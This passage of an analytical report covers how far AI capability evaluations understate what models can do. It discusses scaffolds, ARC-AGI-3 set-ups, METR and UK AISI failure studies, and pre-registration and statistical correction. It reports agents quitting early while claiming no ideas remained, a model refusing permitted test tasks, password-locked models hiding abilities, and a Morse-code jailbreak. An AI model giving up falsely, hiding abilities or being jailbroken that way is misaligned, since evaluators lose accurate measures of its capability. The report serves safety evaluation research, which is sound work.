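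One effective change was to tell the agent that near-perfect results were possible and that a score of about 4 on the judge's scale was far from the best. With a budget of 1,000 scores, this advice also raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' normalised scale. The other successful method was to replace the agent, whenever it tried to finish, with a new copy that received a summary of the work and all the saved results. Frequently condensing the agent's record of its own work also helped.

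Other ways of making the agent work longer failed. When the researchers refused to accept a final answer until the agent had used 95% of its budget, it wasted scores by testing the same instructions in larger and larger batches. When they told it to work harder each time it submitted an answer, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent insisting that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. A manager agent that divided the budget among helpers did not improve results, nor did a long prompt urging the model to really try.

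These failures make the successful methods more informative because they show that extra instructions and longer runs don't automatically help. But the researchers gave no scores for the manager agent or the long prompt, and warned that both might work with more development, so a reader can count some of the failures but can't calculate an average gain. The experiments also covered only five hidden judges and one type of task. The advice about what score to aim for depends on knowing that a good solution exists, which an evaluator may not know about a new and dangerous task. An attacker could still tell a model that a task is possible without knowing whether it is.

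### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's earlier reasoning

Changing the set-up also had a large effect on scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that human testers could solve every game. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in an adapted set-up and 49.8% in the standard one.

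The standard set-up is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. According to the testing policy of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, the adapted set-up uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. It keeps the model's reasoning available from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. The policy requires ARC Prize to publish the two sets of results separately and label them clearly.

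ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives unusually complete figures for the model's predecessor, which was tested at every level of reasoning effort in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
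| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

ARC Prize led with the best score in each set-up, 62.7% for the standard one and 99.9% for the adapted one, a difference of 37 points. At equal effort, the average gain was 54 points. Reporting the best scores made the gain look smaller here, although it usually exaggerates gains. The adapted scores were all close to the maximum, so choosing the best one added little, while choosing the best standard score raised the baseline considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 29.7 points, less than its predecessor, because it started from a higher score and reached the maximum.

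The adapted set-up raised scores while spending less on computing. At maximum effort, the test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 in the adapted set-up and $26,000 in the standard one, and the adapted set-up was cheaper at every other effort level. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before each move. Starace similarly found that the planning scaffolds used fewer tool calls than ReAct. An outsider with a small budget could therefore achieve gains like these.

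OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of only 7.8% puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. Staff read the records and found that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of long histories. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

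OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for such a fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had recently set a record of 30.2%. The new settings put OpenAI's model ahead, but the comparison favours OpenAI because its model used settings from outside the official set-up. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, agreed that using different settings for different companies could be unfair, but accepted it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

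To measure what a model can do, evaluators should use the adapted score, since users of OpenAI's products already get these features. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and comparing it with the adapted score shows how much ability a plain scaffold can miss.

More complicated scaffolds do not always do well on these games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the foundation's own test of OpenClaw, a scaffold it had adapted with memory and tools for running code. The adapted scaffold scored 5.2% on the public games and cost $2,912. Another entry scored 63.1%, but the two may use different models, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold.

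### Why these results became public

Carlini contacted the CORE-Bench team because he had found a large gain. If Opus 4.5 had scored 44% in Claude Code, he would have had little to report, and the poor result for Opus 4.1 might also have stayed private. The 36-point gain was therefore selected in the same way as most published successes, and is poor evidence of how often changing the scaffold helps.

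METR had a different incentive, because a null result defended its earlier work. People had doubted its time horizons because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better than its own scaffolds. METR's extra checks on the companies' scaffolds make bias less likely, but it still had less reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to keep improving those scaffolds. METR also mentioned in a footnote that earlier trials with three other models had shown no major improvement. It gave no scores, so a review that pools numerical results would have to leave those trials out.

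OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 set-up because the score looked too low. It said it had previously traced surprisingly low scores on public benchmarks to lost reasoning, which suggests that scores fairly often understate what models can do for this reason. But a developer has little reason to investigate a score that looks surprisingly good. ARC Prize now tests models in both set-ups itself, so new pairs of scores depend less on whether a developer is unhappy with a result.

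Starace's study is the best evidence about typical gains, because the plan was public before the results existed and the paper includes every combination. But the average of 3 to 8 points applies only to two alternatives to ReAct on one benchmark. The study is much weaker evidence about the best possible gain, because Starace used the same short prompts for every model, whereas the developers of Claude Code and Codex had spent far more effort fitting a scaffold to their own models.

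Starace recommends that evaluators try at least one alternative scaffold, and the data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. At Level 2, choosing the best of the three scaffolds for each model would have added an average of 11.5 points to ReAct's score. Trying only one alternative, and keeping ReAct when it did better, would have added about 8 points with either planning scaffold. These figures are slightly inflated because the scaffolds were chosen and scored on the same questions. The alternative also has to differ from the baseline in a way that affects the model's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator could have tried several new ways of planning moves and still missed most of GPT-6 Astra's ability if all of them discarded the model's reasoning between moves.

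## Evidence that the public record misses achievable gains

Until OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, readers of the published results could not have known that two settings were lowering it. Publishing every failed attempt would not have revealed this, because nobody had yet made the attempt that produced the gain.

Gains like this one are the strongest evidence that the public record understates what elicitation can achieve. An achievable gain can be missing from the record because nobody has invented the method, nobody tried it on a model before a newer one took over, a company kept it private for commercial reasons, or an organisation withheld it as dangerous. All four make the best achievable gain look smaller than it is.

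### Methods that nobody has invented yet

In March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang". He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities at release, and that people would discover it over the coming years (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Researchers discover some ways of eliciting a model's capabilities only after its release. The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting appeared in 2022, about two years after GPT-3, so an evaluator who tested GPT-3 at release would probably have missed the method. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, a dangerous behaviour that researchers found only after the system's release.

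Such cases prove that evaluators miss achievable gains, but they don't show how much a new model will gain from future methods. A later method may also work only on later models. Somebody has to test it on an old model to learn whether that model could have performed better, and few researchers have a reason to.

### Work that stops when a new model arrives

Statisticians call a measurement censored when the study ends before the event of interest. If a patient is still alive when a five-year trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least five years. The best gain found on a model is censored in the same way if people stop looking for larger gains when its successor appears.

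Suppose, as in the earlier example, that true gains average 1 point with a standard deviation of 3, and that researchers try ten methods a month. The expected best gain is 5.6 points after one month and 8.5 after ten. If everyone moves to a new model after the first month, the old model's record stays at 5.6, and a later reader may take that for the model's limit.

Tests before release end even sooner. The American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), called their results for OpenAI's o1 a partial assessment at a particular point in time. METR reported that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini. A few days of work on the scaffold had brought substantial improvements, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. If scores are still rising when access ends, the model could probably score higher with more work.

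Practical obstacles also keep people from trying a method on a model. In early 2024, METR looked for stronger public agents to compare with its own and had difficulty finding any that would work on its tasks. Reflexion and LATS, two well-known designs, are built for tasks that let an agent submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

The same restriction affects newer results. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes by agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR did not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because they never saw the maintainers' objections, whereas a human developer would normally get comments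 and try again. The scores don't show how many of the rejected changes an agent could have repaired after one round of comments.

### Gains that companies keep private

The evidence for commercial secrecy is mostly indirect. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. The index covers far more than elicitation, so the fall shows that developers have become less open but not that they are hiding large gains.

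Developers usually announce SWE-bench scores when they release a model, but in 2025 the makers of Claude Code and Cursor did not advertise scores for these coding tools. One possible reason is that the companies had gains they preferred not to publish. The tools may also have made programmers' work easier without raising benchmark scores much, which would fit the fact that METR did not find a gain from Claude Code on METR's tasks.

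A gain that a company builds into a product is only partly hidden, because an evaluator can buy the product and test it. Methods that developers use only internally are a larger gap in the public record, because outsiders can neither test nor count them. A former employee or a thief could still take these methods elsewhere.

### Results withheld as dangerous

Song and colleagues write that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may want to warn others so that they can reduce the risk, but that the methods used to elicit the dangerous ability may be too sensitive to share. If organisations issue the warning and withhold the methods, the public may learn that a model has a dangerous ability but not how testers elicited it or how much they raised the score. A reviewer would then have no number to include in a pooled estimate.

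Partial disclosure can also leave gaps in the public record. UK AISI published a detailed analysis of how nine models behaved in hacking tests, but it replaced the names of the models and their two developers with letters and used tasks from a private collection. Readers can learn how the models failed but cannot attribute the results to particular models.

An institute that tries hard to elicit knowledge about weapons may withhold the details whether it succeeds or fails, so adding all such results to the public record could raise or lower the average gain. Secrecy is also greatest for the abilities that matter most to a safety evaluation, which is one reason so much of the public evidence concerns mathematics and programming.

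### Fixable errors in GPT-4o's failed runs

Researchers can look for missed gains without a better elicitation method by reading a model's failures and judging which look avoidable. METR did this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It ran the model ten times on each of 77 tasks, using a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a way to submit answers. The tasks would take a person anywhere from a few minutes to many hours.

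Trained reviewers picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR sorted the mistakes by how hard they seemed to fix:

- 78 (51%) were "spurious", meaning that general improvements to the scaffold or further training could fix them fairly easily.
- 6 (4%) seemed to need a fix specific to the task, which might make the model worse at other tasks.
- 68 (45%) seemed to reflect a real limit of the model.

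In one spurious failure, the agent put so much blank space in a command that the run broke down. More often, agents made ordinary errors of reasoning or planning. In 18 runs, the agent submitted an answer long before it had enough information or had used up its budget.

METR then tested what would happen if one type of error disappeared. It chose ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that did not contain the error. They repeated this whenever the error came back. With these corrections, four of the ten runs succeeded.

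Removing an error doesn't guarantee success, because a run can contain several errors that would each make it fail. In three of the six runs that still failed, the agent kept repeating nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 runs, and 31 of those failures have a fixable main error. If every repair led to success, the score would rise from 40% to 71%. If only four in ten did, it would rise to about 52%.

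Even the second figure would be a poor forecast, because METR hand-picked the ten runs. All of them showed an error that seemed easy to correct, and they came from tasks known to produce many spurious failures. Correcting the other fixable errors might help less. Even if METR had chosen the ten runs at random, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 12% to 74%.

Some of the four successes may also have been luck. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will sometimes succeed on a second try without any repair. METR did not describe a control group in which staff restarted failed runs from the same points and accepted whatever the agent did next. But METR repaired only one type of error, and more runs might have succeeded if it had also stopped the agents from looping.

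Finding an error that looks fixable is also easier than fixing it. METR knew of no change that would take only a few hours and substantially improve the agent. It found that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the unsupported conclusion in all 20 cases it was shown, so a scaffold might be able to catch the error automatically. But all 20 cases contained the error, so a checker that objected to every action would have scored just as well. A METR researcher later estimated that, for earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of the problems METR classed as spurious.

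### Refusals and idle runs in hacking tests

UK AISI's later, much larger analysis covers nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times, which gave 6,390 records. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those attempts, 95% of its messages apologised for being unable to comply. It usually submitted these apologies through the answer tool, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

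Refusals can hide a lot of ability. If a model solves 28% of all attempts but refuses 30% of them, it has solved 40% of those it did not refuse. The refused tasks may be harder, so its success rate could be below 40% if it never refused. But an attacker who can modify a model can often train it to stop refusing, and would care about the higher figure.

Other models gave up by declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or repeatedly summarising their progress. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although they could make progress in this scaffold only by using tools. Two models used very little reasoning even though the testers had set it to "high". The newest models almost never gave up in these ways, which suggests that giving up hid less of their ability. However, 31% of the records for one of them contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

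This analysis covers thousands of attempts, so it provides better evidence than METR's about how common such problems are, but less evidence about how much performance could improve. UK AISI did not repair any runs and noted that the data do not show which problems would respond to different prompts, a different scaffold or a method for bypassing refusals.

### The *Frontier Lag* audit

Gringras and Salahshoor looked for a different gap, between the models that researchers test and the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and got 112,303 results. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts for papers that had tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result, which left 18,574. They estimate that the search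 found about 60% of the relevant papers in two related subject areas, and the ones it missed seemed to use slightly older models.

The gap for each paper is the difference in Epoch Capabilities Index score between the best model available on the test date and the strongest model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best available models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so this gap corresponds to about ten months of progress.

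For papers without a test date, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and the result depends heavily on that guess. The median gap would be 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. The 746 papers that stated their test date had a median gap of 3.52 points, equivalent to a little over three months of progress. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, who might also use newer models, so neither 10.45 nor 3.52 is clearly right for the whole literature. Both are above zero, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year under the 180-day assumption.

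Gringras and Salahshoor registered their plan in advance and listed their departures from it. The most serious was continuing the project after two human coders agreed on papers' main models less often than the plan required. The project should have stopped, but a check that did not follow the registered rule made the agreement look high enough. Other ways of defining the main model give median gaps between 10.45 and 14.01 points, so the mistake probably did not create the gap.

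The audit also found no evidence for the common suspicion that papers reporting AI failures test older models than papers reporting successes. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This interval leaves room for only a tiny effect in the suspected direction. However, the labels for positive and negative conclusions were slightly less accurate than planned, and the test compared only the age and strength of the models, so negative papers could still have used worse prompts or fewer tools.

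### Old models and poor elicitation

Testing an old model and failing to elicit what a model can do are separate errors. Suppose a paper reports that an older model scores 50% with a plain prompt, though it could reach 60% with good tools. The newest model would score 75% with the same prompt and 85% with good tools. Someone who takes the paper's result as a measure of current AI underestimates it by 35 points, but the result is only 10 points below what the older model can do. The audit's figure of 10.45 index points measures the error from testing old models, so it can't be used to estimate the error from poor elicitation.

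An illustration in the audit shows how easily elicitation effects become mixed with differences between models. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and removes reasoning, tools, scaffolding and other elements in nine steps, which lowers the score to a hypothetical 9.9%. Only three of the steps use direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The scaffolding step, for example, replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 71-point drop is therefore not an elicitation gap for any single model, and Gringras and Salahshoor present it only as an illustration.

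The audit's evidence about elicitation comes from what papers disclose. Among papers that tested a model capable of reasoning at length, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of available full texts (111 of 524) stated whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools stated whether the model had any, and 1.2% reported every setting that applied. Full texts were available for only about a quarter of the papers, and an unusually large share of them came from medicine.

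Readers usually can't tell whether a paper used reasoning, because a paper that doesn't mention it may still have used it. These percentages therefore don't show that 79% of the papers elicited their models badly. If a paper that doesn't mention reasoning reports that a model failed, the cause could be a real limit, a weak model or a reasoning mode that was switched off.

The audit also suggests that old models still get plenty of attention after their successors arrive. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026. But the audit excluded papers that only develop a prompting technique, so it can't show whether anyone was still looking for better ways to use GPT-4o.

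### Can outside evaluators find the large gains?

In 2025, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at Conjecture, argued that AI models have large untapped abilities and that safety rules ignore them. Developers race to train the next model instead of studying the current one, so by the time a model's test score reaches a danger threshold, its actual abilities may already be far past it. Alfour wrote that to find those abilities, today's evaluators would have to be better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

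Critics replied that METR had spent months improving its scaffold for GPT-4 and gained less than it would have by waiting about six months for developers to train their models better. Newer results also supported the critics. Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench Verified with only a command line, compared with about 74% in a fuller set-up. In their view, reinforcement learning had already brought out most of the easily reached abilities, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for.

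Alfour replied that METR does not build coding agents for a living, and that companies such as Cursor exist because good scaffolds are worth paying for. A critic asked for a concrete task that current models failed but could do with better elicitation. Alfour named only general approaches, including prompting, fine-tuning and sampling, and argued that failing to think of examples now is weak evidence of what people will know in three years. That is a fair point about methods nobody has invented, but it makes the claim hard to test, since no amount of failed effort today would count against it.

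The comparison with waiting also has a weakness. It shows that scaffold work was a slow way to get a better agent, which matters to someone choosing how to spend six months, but an evaluator needs to know what other people could get the present model to do. Part of what the developers achieved in those six months was also elicitation on a larger scale, such as OpenAI's further training of GPT-4. One critic accepted this and was more worried about gains from training than about gains from scaffolds. A well-funded group with a stolen or openly released model might be able to do such training itself.

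The two sides disagreed less about tasks that developers had neglected. Some critics expected larger hidden gains in work such as operating a web browser by sight or running a small shop, because companies had put far less effort into these than into coding. One critic proposed a rough upper limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on neglected tasks as on equally difficult tasks it was trained for. This gives evaluators a numerical estimate, but someone must decide which tasks are equally difficult, and the limit would fail for any task at which models are unexpectedly good.

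Later evidence fits this middle position. Claude Code and Codex brought no measurable gain on METR's mostly technical tasks, while two settings made a very large difference on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Dangerous tasks are more likely to resemble the games in that few people have publicly worked on getting models to do them well.

Researchers could directly test whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people applied everything they have learned since, a question raised in the 2025 exchange. They could take a retired model, start from the score its evaluators reported at release, and add newer scaffolds, prompts and light fine-tuning within a fixed budget. The increase would measure how much those evaluators had missed, excluding gains that depend on methods still secret or unknown. Repeating this for several models chosen in advance would avoid relying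 on cases where somebody happened to notice a large gain.

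## Pre-registration, reporting failures and statistical correction

Choosing the retired models before anyone knows the results would be a simple form of pre-registration. Researchers can also log their failed attempts, and readers can correct published gains statistically. Each remedy removes only some of the biases. The best evidence that any of them works comes from psychology.

### Registered Reports

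For a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Once the editors accept a plan, they must publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. The researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

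The psychology comparison mentioned earlier comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. Results were positive in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 40 to 64 percentage points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

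However, researchers chose which format to use, and a guarantee of publication is most useful to someone who expects a null result. Researchers also often use the format to try to replicate doubtful findings. *Registered Reports*, for example, introduced an early collection of 15 replication articles.

*Registered reports: an early example and analysis* examined one parapsychology journal, where 11 of 131 statistical tests (8.4%) were significant in Registered Reports, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in other papers. The topic of the study did not explain the difference. If extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, which is close to the rate in Registered Reports and far below the rate in the other papers. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to the choice of hypotheses.

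Registered Reports don't seem to be duller, either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 reviewers rated Registered Reports and ordinary papers on similar topics. The ratings showed no difference in novelty or creativity, and Registered Reports scored much higher for rigour.

There is less evidence that pre-registration reduces bias when publication is not guaranteed. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for pre-registration with similar studies that had not. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects. One possible reason is that researchers can pre-register a study and still leave it unpublished when it fails. Pre-registration therefore corrects for unpublished failures only if somebody has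 promised to publish the result, or later checks which registered studies never appeared.

### Registering an open-ended search

A clinical trial tests a treatment that the researchers chose in advance. In elicitation, a tester reads the failed runs, thinks of a repair, tries it and reads the next failures, so nobody can list the methods beforehand. Starace could register a full plan because the study compared three fixed scaffolds, and even then had to depart from it several times. For an open-ended search, the plan has to fix the conditions of the search instead:

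- **Models.** The plan names the exact versions and the provider.
- **Baseline effort.** The baseline gets a stated share of the tuning, for example the same number of hours as the new methods.
- **Budget.** The plan limits staff time and computing, for example to 200 hours and $20,000.
- **Stopping rule.** The search ends when the budget runs out, or when 20 attempts in a row have added less than 2 points.
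- **Development tasks.** The team can try anything on these, as often as it likes.
- **Sealed test set.** The team never sees these tasks. An outsider runs the baseline and one final method on them, once.
- **Analysis.** The plan states how to count crashed runs and how large a gain must be to matter.

The team can search freely on the development tasks without biasing the final estimate, because a method's luck on those tasks does not carry over to new ones. But if the team tests ten finalists on the sealed set and reports the best, the winner's curse returns.

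The sealed set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is only 50 questions. The standard error of a gain g is the square root of (d − g²) / n, where n is the number of questions and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two methods gets right. If d is 20% and the true gain is 5 points, the standard error with 50 questions is about 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting that gain would require about 620 questions.

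Sealed tests already exist for other purposes. NIST, the American standards agency, has a programme called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that runs volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment. Its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video. An elicitation team could submit a finished scaffold in the same way. But if the model runs only on its developer's servers, the test has to send the questions to those servers, so they may be safe to use only once.

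METR proposed a similar division between development and test tasks in March 2024, with a different stopping rule. Evaluators keep working on the development tasks until they have fixed every "spurious" failure and dealt with all major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. An outsider can check whether they have done so by reading the records of failed test runs. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its advice as reasoned guesses.

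METR lets evaluators repair spurious failures on the test tasks too, or count those runs as successes, because it aims to estimate what a model could do with more work. A study of gains would need to change this rule, because making these repairs only for the new method would overstate its gain over the baseline. The registered plan should apply the same repairs to both.

A team can follow its plan perfectly and still do a weak search for elicitation methods. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at the British AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would solve more tasks. The team could save its best method after 50, 100 and 200 hours, and the outsider could run all three on the sealed set, provided the team reports every score. If the score is still rising at 200 hours, readers know that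 the search ended too soon because of its budget. METR also suggests asking a second team to try to beat the result.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol and earlier trials

The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for its own researchers. It includes setting an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis, running a pilot study and preventing test data from leaking into development. Researchers are also expected to be thorough, repairing egregious failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. The institute's public summary mentions no fixed budget, stopping rule or public plan.

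The protocol and a registered study have different purposes. The checklist should make the institute's experiments better and easier to compare, but it does little to correct the public record because outsiders can't see the failures that researchers share internally. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute has also said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

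PREP-Eval is a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations in general. After setting the goals, the design and the project plan, evaluators file all three in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. Their final report must explain every departure from the plan. Evaluators can return to an earlier phase as long as the original version stays on file, which suits a search for better elicitation methods. Carro and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what evaluators report.

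A dishonest team could run its experiments first and register afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan, since a team that has already finished can't easily accept changes. Testing before release is a stronger safeguard, because evaluators can't choose a plan to suit results from a model they don't yet have. The International Network defines pre-registration as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before evaluators start to set up the model.

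Machine learning researchers have tried pre-registration only on a small scale. *Reproducibility* cites workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and notes that such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. It also cites a survey in which researchers said that pre-registration made projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it. Delay is a particular problem for elicitation, because a newer model may replace the one to be studied before reviewers approve the plan.

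A registered search of this kind prevents a team from tuning on the test questions, stopping when the score happens to be high or choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. It cannot find gains from methods the team never thought of, and if the sealed set is made from published questions, memorised answers would still raise scores.

### A log of attempts

Registration covers planned studies, but much elicitation is informal. A log of attempts would include this work too, along with its failures. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. If a program tests 500 wordings of a prompt and finds one that works, the team could log one success, or one success and 499 failures. The most useful rule is probably to log each distinct idea once per model and task set, with the number of variants tried. Readers can then use the entries to estimate how often ideas succeed, and the number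 of variants to estimate how much luck contributed to the best score.

The table lists a minimum set of fields. Several come from the records that the International Network asks evaluators to keep, including the settings they tried and discarded.

| Field | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|
| Date, model version and provider | Whether two entries tested the same system |
| Method and code version | Which entries are variants of one idea |
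| Task set, marked as development or test | Whether the score comes from fresh questions |
| Baseline score and effort | Whether a weak baseline explains the gain |
| Variants, runs, hours and computing | How hard the team tried and how much luck to expect |
| Gain with its error range | Which gains the attempt rules out |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the method failed, the software broke or the money ran out |

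The *Frontier Lag* audit found that many published papers don't report even the basic settings. Papers do, however, contain more failures than leaderboards suggest. *MetaLead* collected all 3,568 results from 43 machine-learning papers, while an earlier dataset that kept only the best results had 295. Of the 3,568, 1,919 were baselines, 809 came from the papers' main methods and 840 came from variations on those methods. Sorting them took care, because one paper called the same method a baseline in its text and "Ours" in its table. A collection like this is an easy way to start a log of attempts, but it can't include those that nobody wrote up.

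A failed attempt may also be weak evidence that a method doesn't work. Suppose a method truly adds 5 points and a team tests it on 50 questions, with a standard error of 6 points. The result will be statistically significant only about 12% of the time, so the team will usually log a useful method as a failure. If the team records a gain of 1 point, plus or minus 12, readers can see that the test ruled out a 20-point gain but not a 10-point one.

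Poor execution is harder to detect than a small sample. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes separating flawed experiments from sound experiments that found nothing, with a third category for unclear cases. Most abandoned elicitation attempts would probably fall into the third category. A team can strengthen its null results by testing its procedure on a model with a known hidden ability, such as the password-locked models that METR recommends for this purpose. If the procedure can't recover that ability, its failure on another model is only weak evidence that the other model has nothing hidden.

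### Cost, secrecy and dangerous details

Logging need not take much time, because evaluation software already records most settings and scores. Explaining why something failed takes longer, so a sensible rule would require an explanation only when the team had spent, say, a day on the attempt. Requiring more might backfire. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* warns that a large number of uncurated, low-effort failure reports could be worse than none.

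Companies may object that competitors could learn from a log which methods work and which don't. They could publish aggregate counts instead. A developer might state that it spent 900 hours on 60 methods for one model, that nine of them added more than 5 points and that the largest gain was 17 points. Readers would then know the success rate without learning what the methods were.

For weapons-related tasks, publishing even the size of the best gain might encourage an attacker. Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluators share sensitive plans with secure third parties or review boards, and a team could similarly file that log confidentially with a government institute. The team could also publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. The institute could then release one combined count for several developers, so that no figure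 pointed to a particular model.

Unlike the other remedies, confidential filing can capture withheld successes as well as failures. But somebody would have to audit the logs, because academics have reason to leave out failures, and a developer that wants its model to look close to its limit has reason to add dozens of failures from half-hearted attempts. An auditor could read a random sample of entries and check the hours and compute spent on each.

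### Funnel plots, regression and selection models

Statistical corrections use the published results to estimate what is missing. The simplest tool is the funnel plot, which shows each gain against its standard error. If a method truly adds 4 points, tests with 1,000 questions should give gains between about 1 and 7, while tests with 50 questions should range from about −8 to 16, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers leave out poor results, the corner where small tests show low or negative gains will be empty.

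A regression turns this lopsidedness into an estimate by fitting the line

gain = b₀ + b₁ × standard error.

The intercept, b₀, is the predicted gain in a study so large that it has no random error. Suppose three published gains are 4, 7 and 10 points, with standard errors of 1, 2.5 and 4. The line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 2, so the corrected gain is 2 points, compared with a simple average of 7.

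Funnel-plot regression assumes that small studies differ from large ones only in their noise and in how often they get published. Benchmarks break this assumption because small tests often contain harder or unusual tasks. DeepScaleR, for example, gained much more on the two small AIME tests than on the larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Even though Hochlehnert and colleagues reported all of these results, a funnel plot would look lopsided and the regression would remove part of a real gain.

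Selection models describe the filter directly. Assume that true gains follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ (tau), and let w(y) be the probability that a team publishes a measured gain of y. The probability density of a published gain y is then

w(y) × f(y) / ∫ w(t) × f(t) dt,

where f is a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + σ², and σ is the study's standard error. The integral is the share of all attempts that teams publish. A common version sets w to 1 for significant results and to an unknown lower value for the rest, and a computer finds the values of μ, τ and w that fit best. If the fitted w is 0.2, each published null result represents five attempts. The earlier formula for gains above a threshold is the special case in which w is zero below the threshold and τ is zero.

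This model needs some published failures. Without them, an analyst has to infer the missing attempts from the exact distribution of published successes, which is almost the same for useless and mildly useful methods. Selection for publication may also work differently in machine learning, where a researcher's decision to publish can depend more on beating the previous record than on statistical significance.

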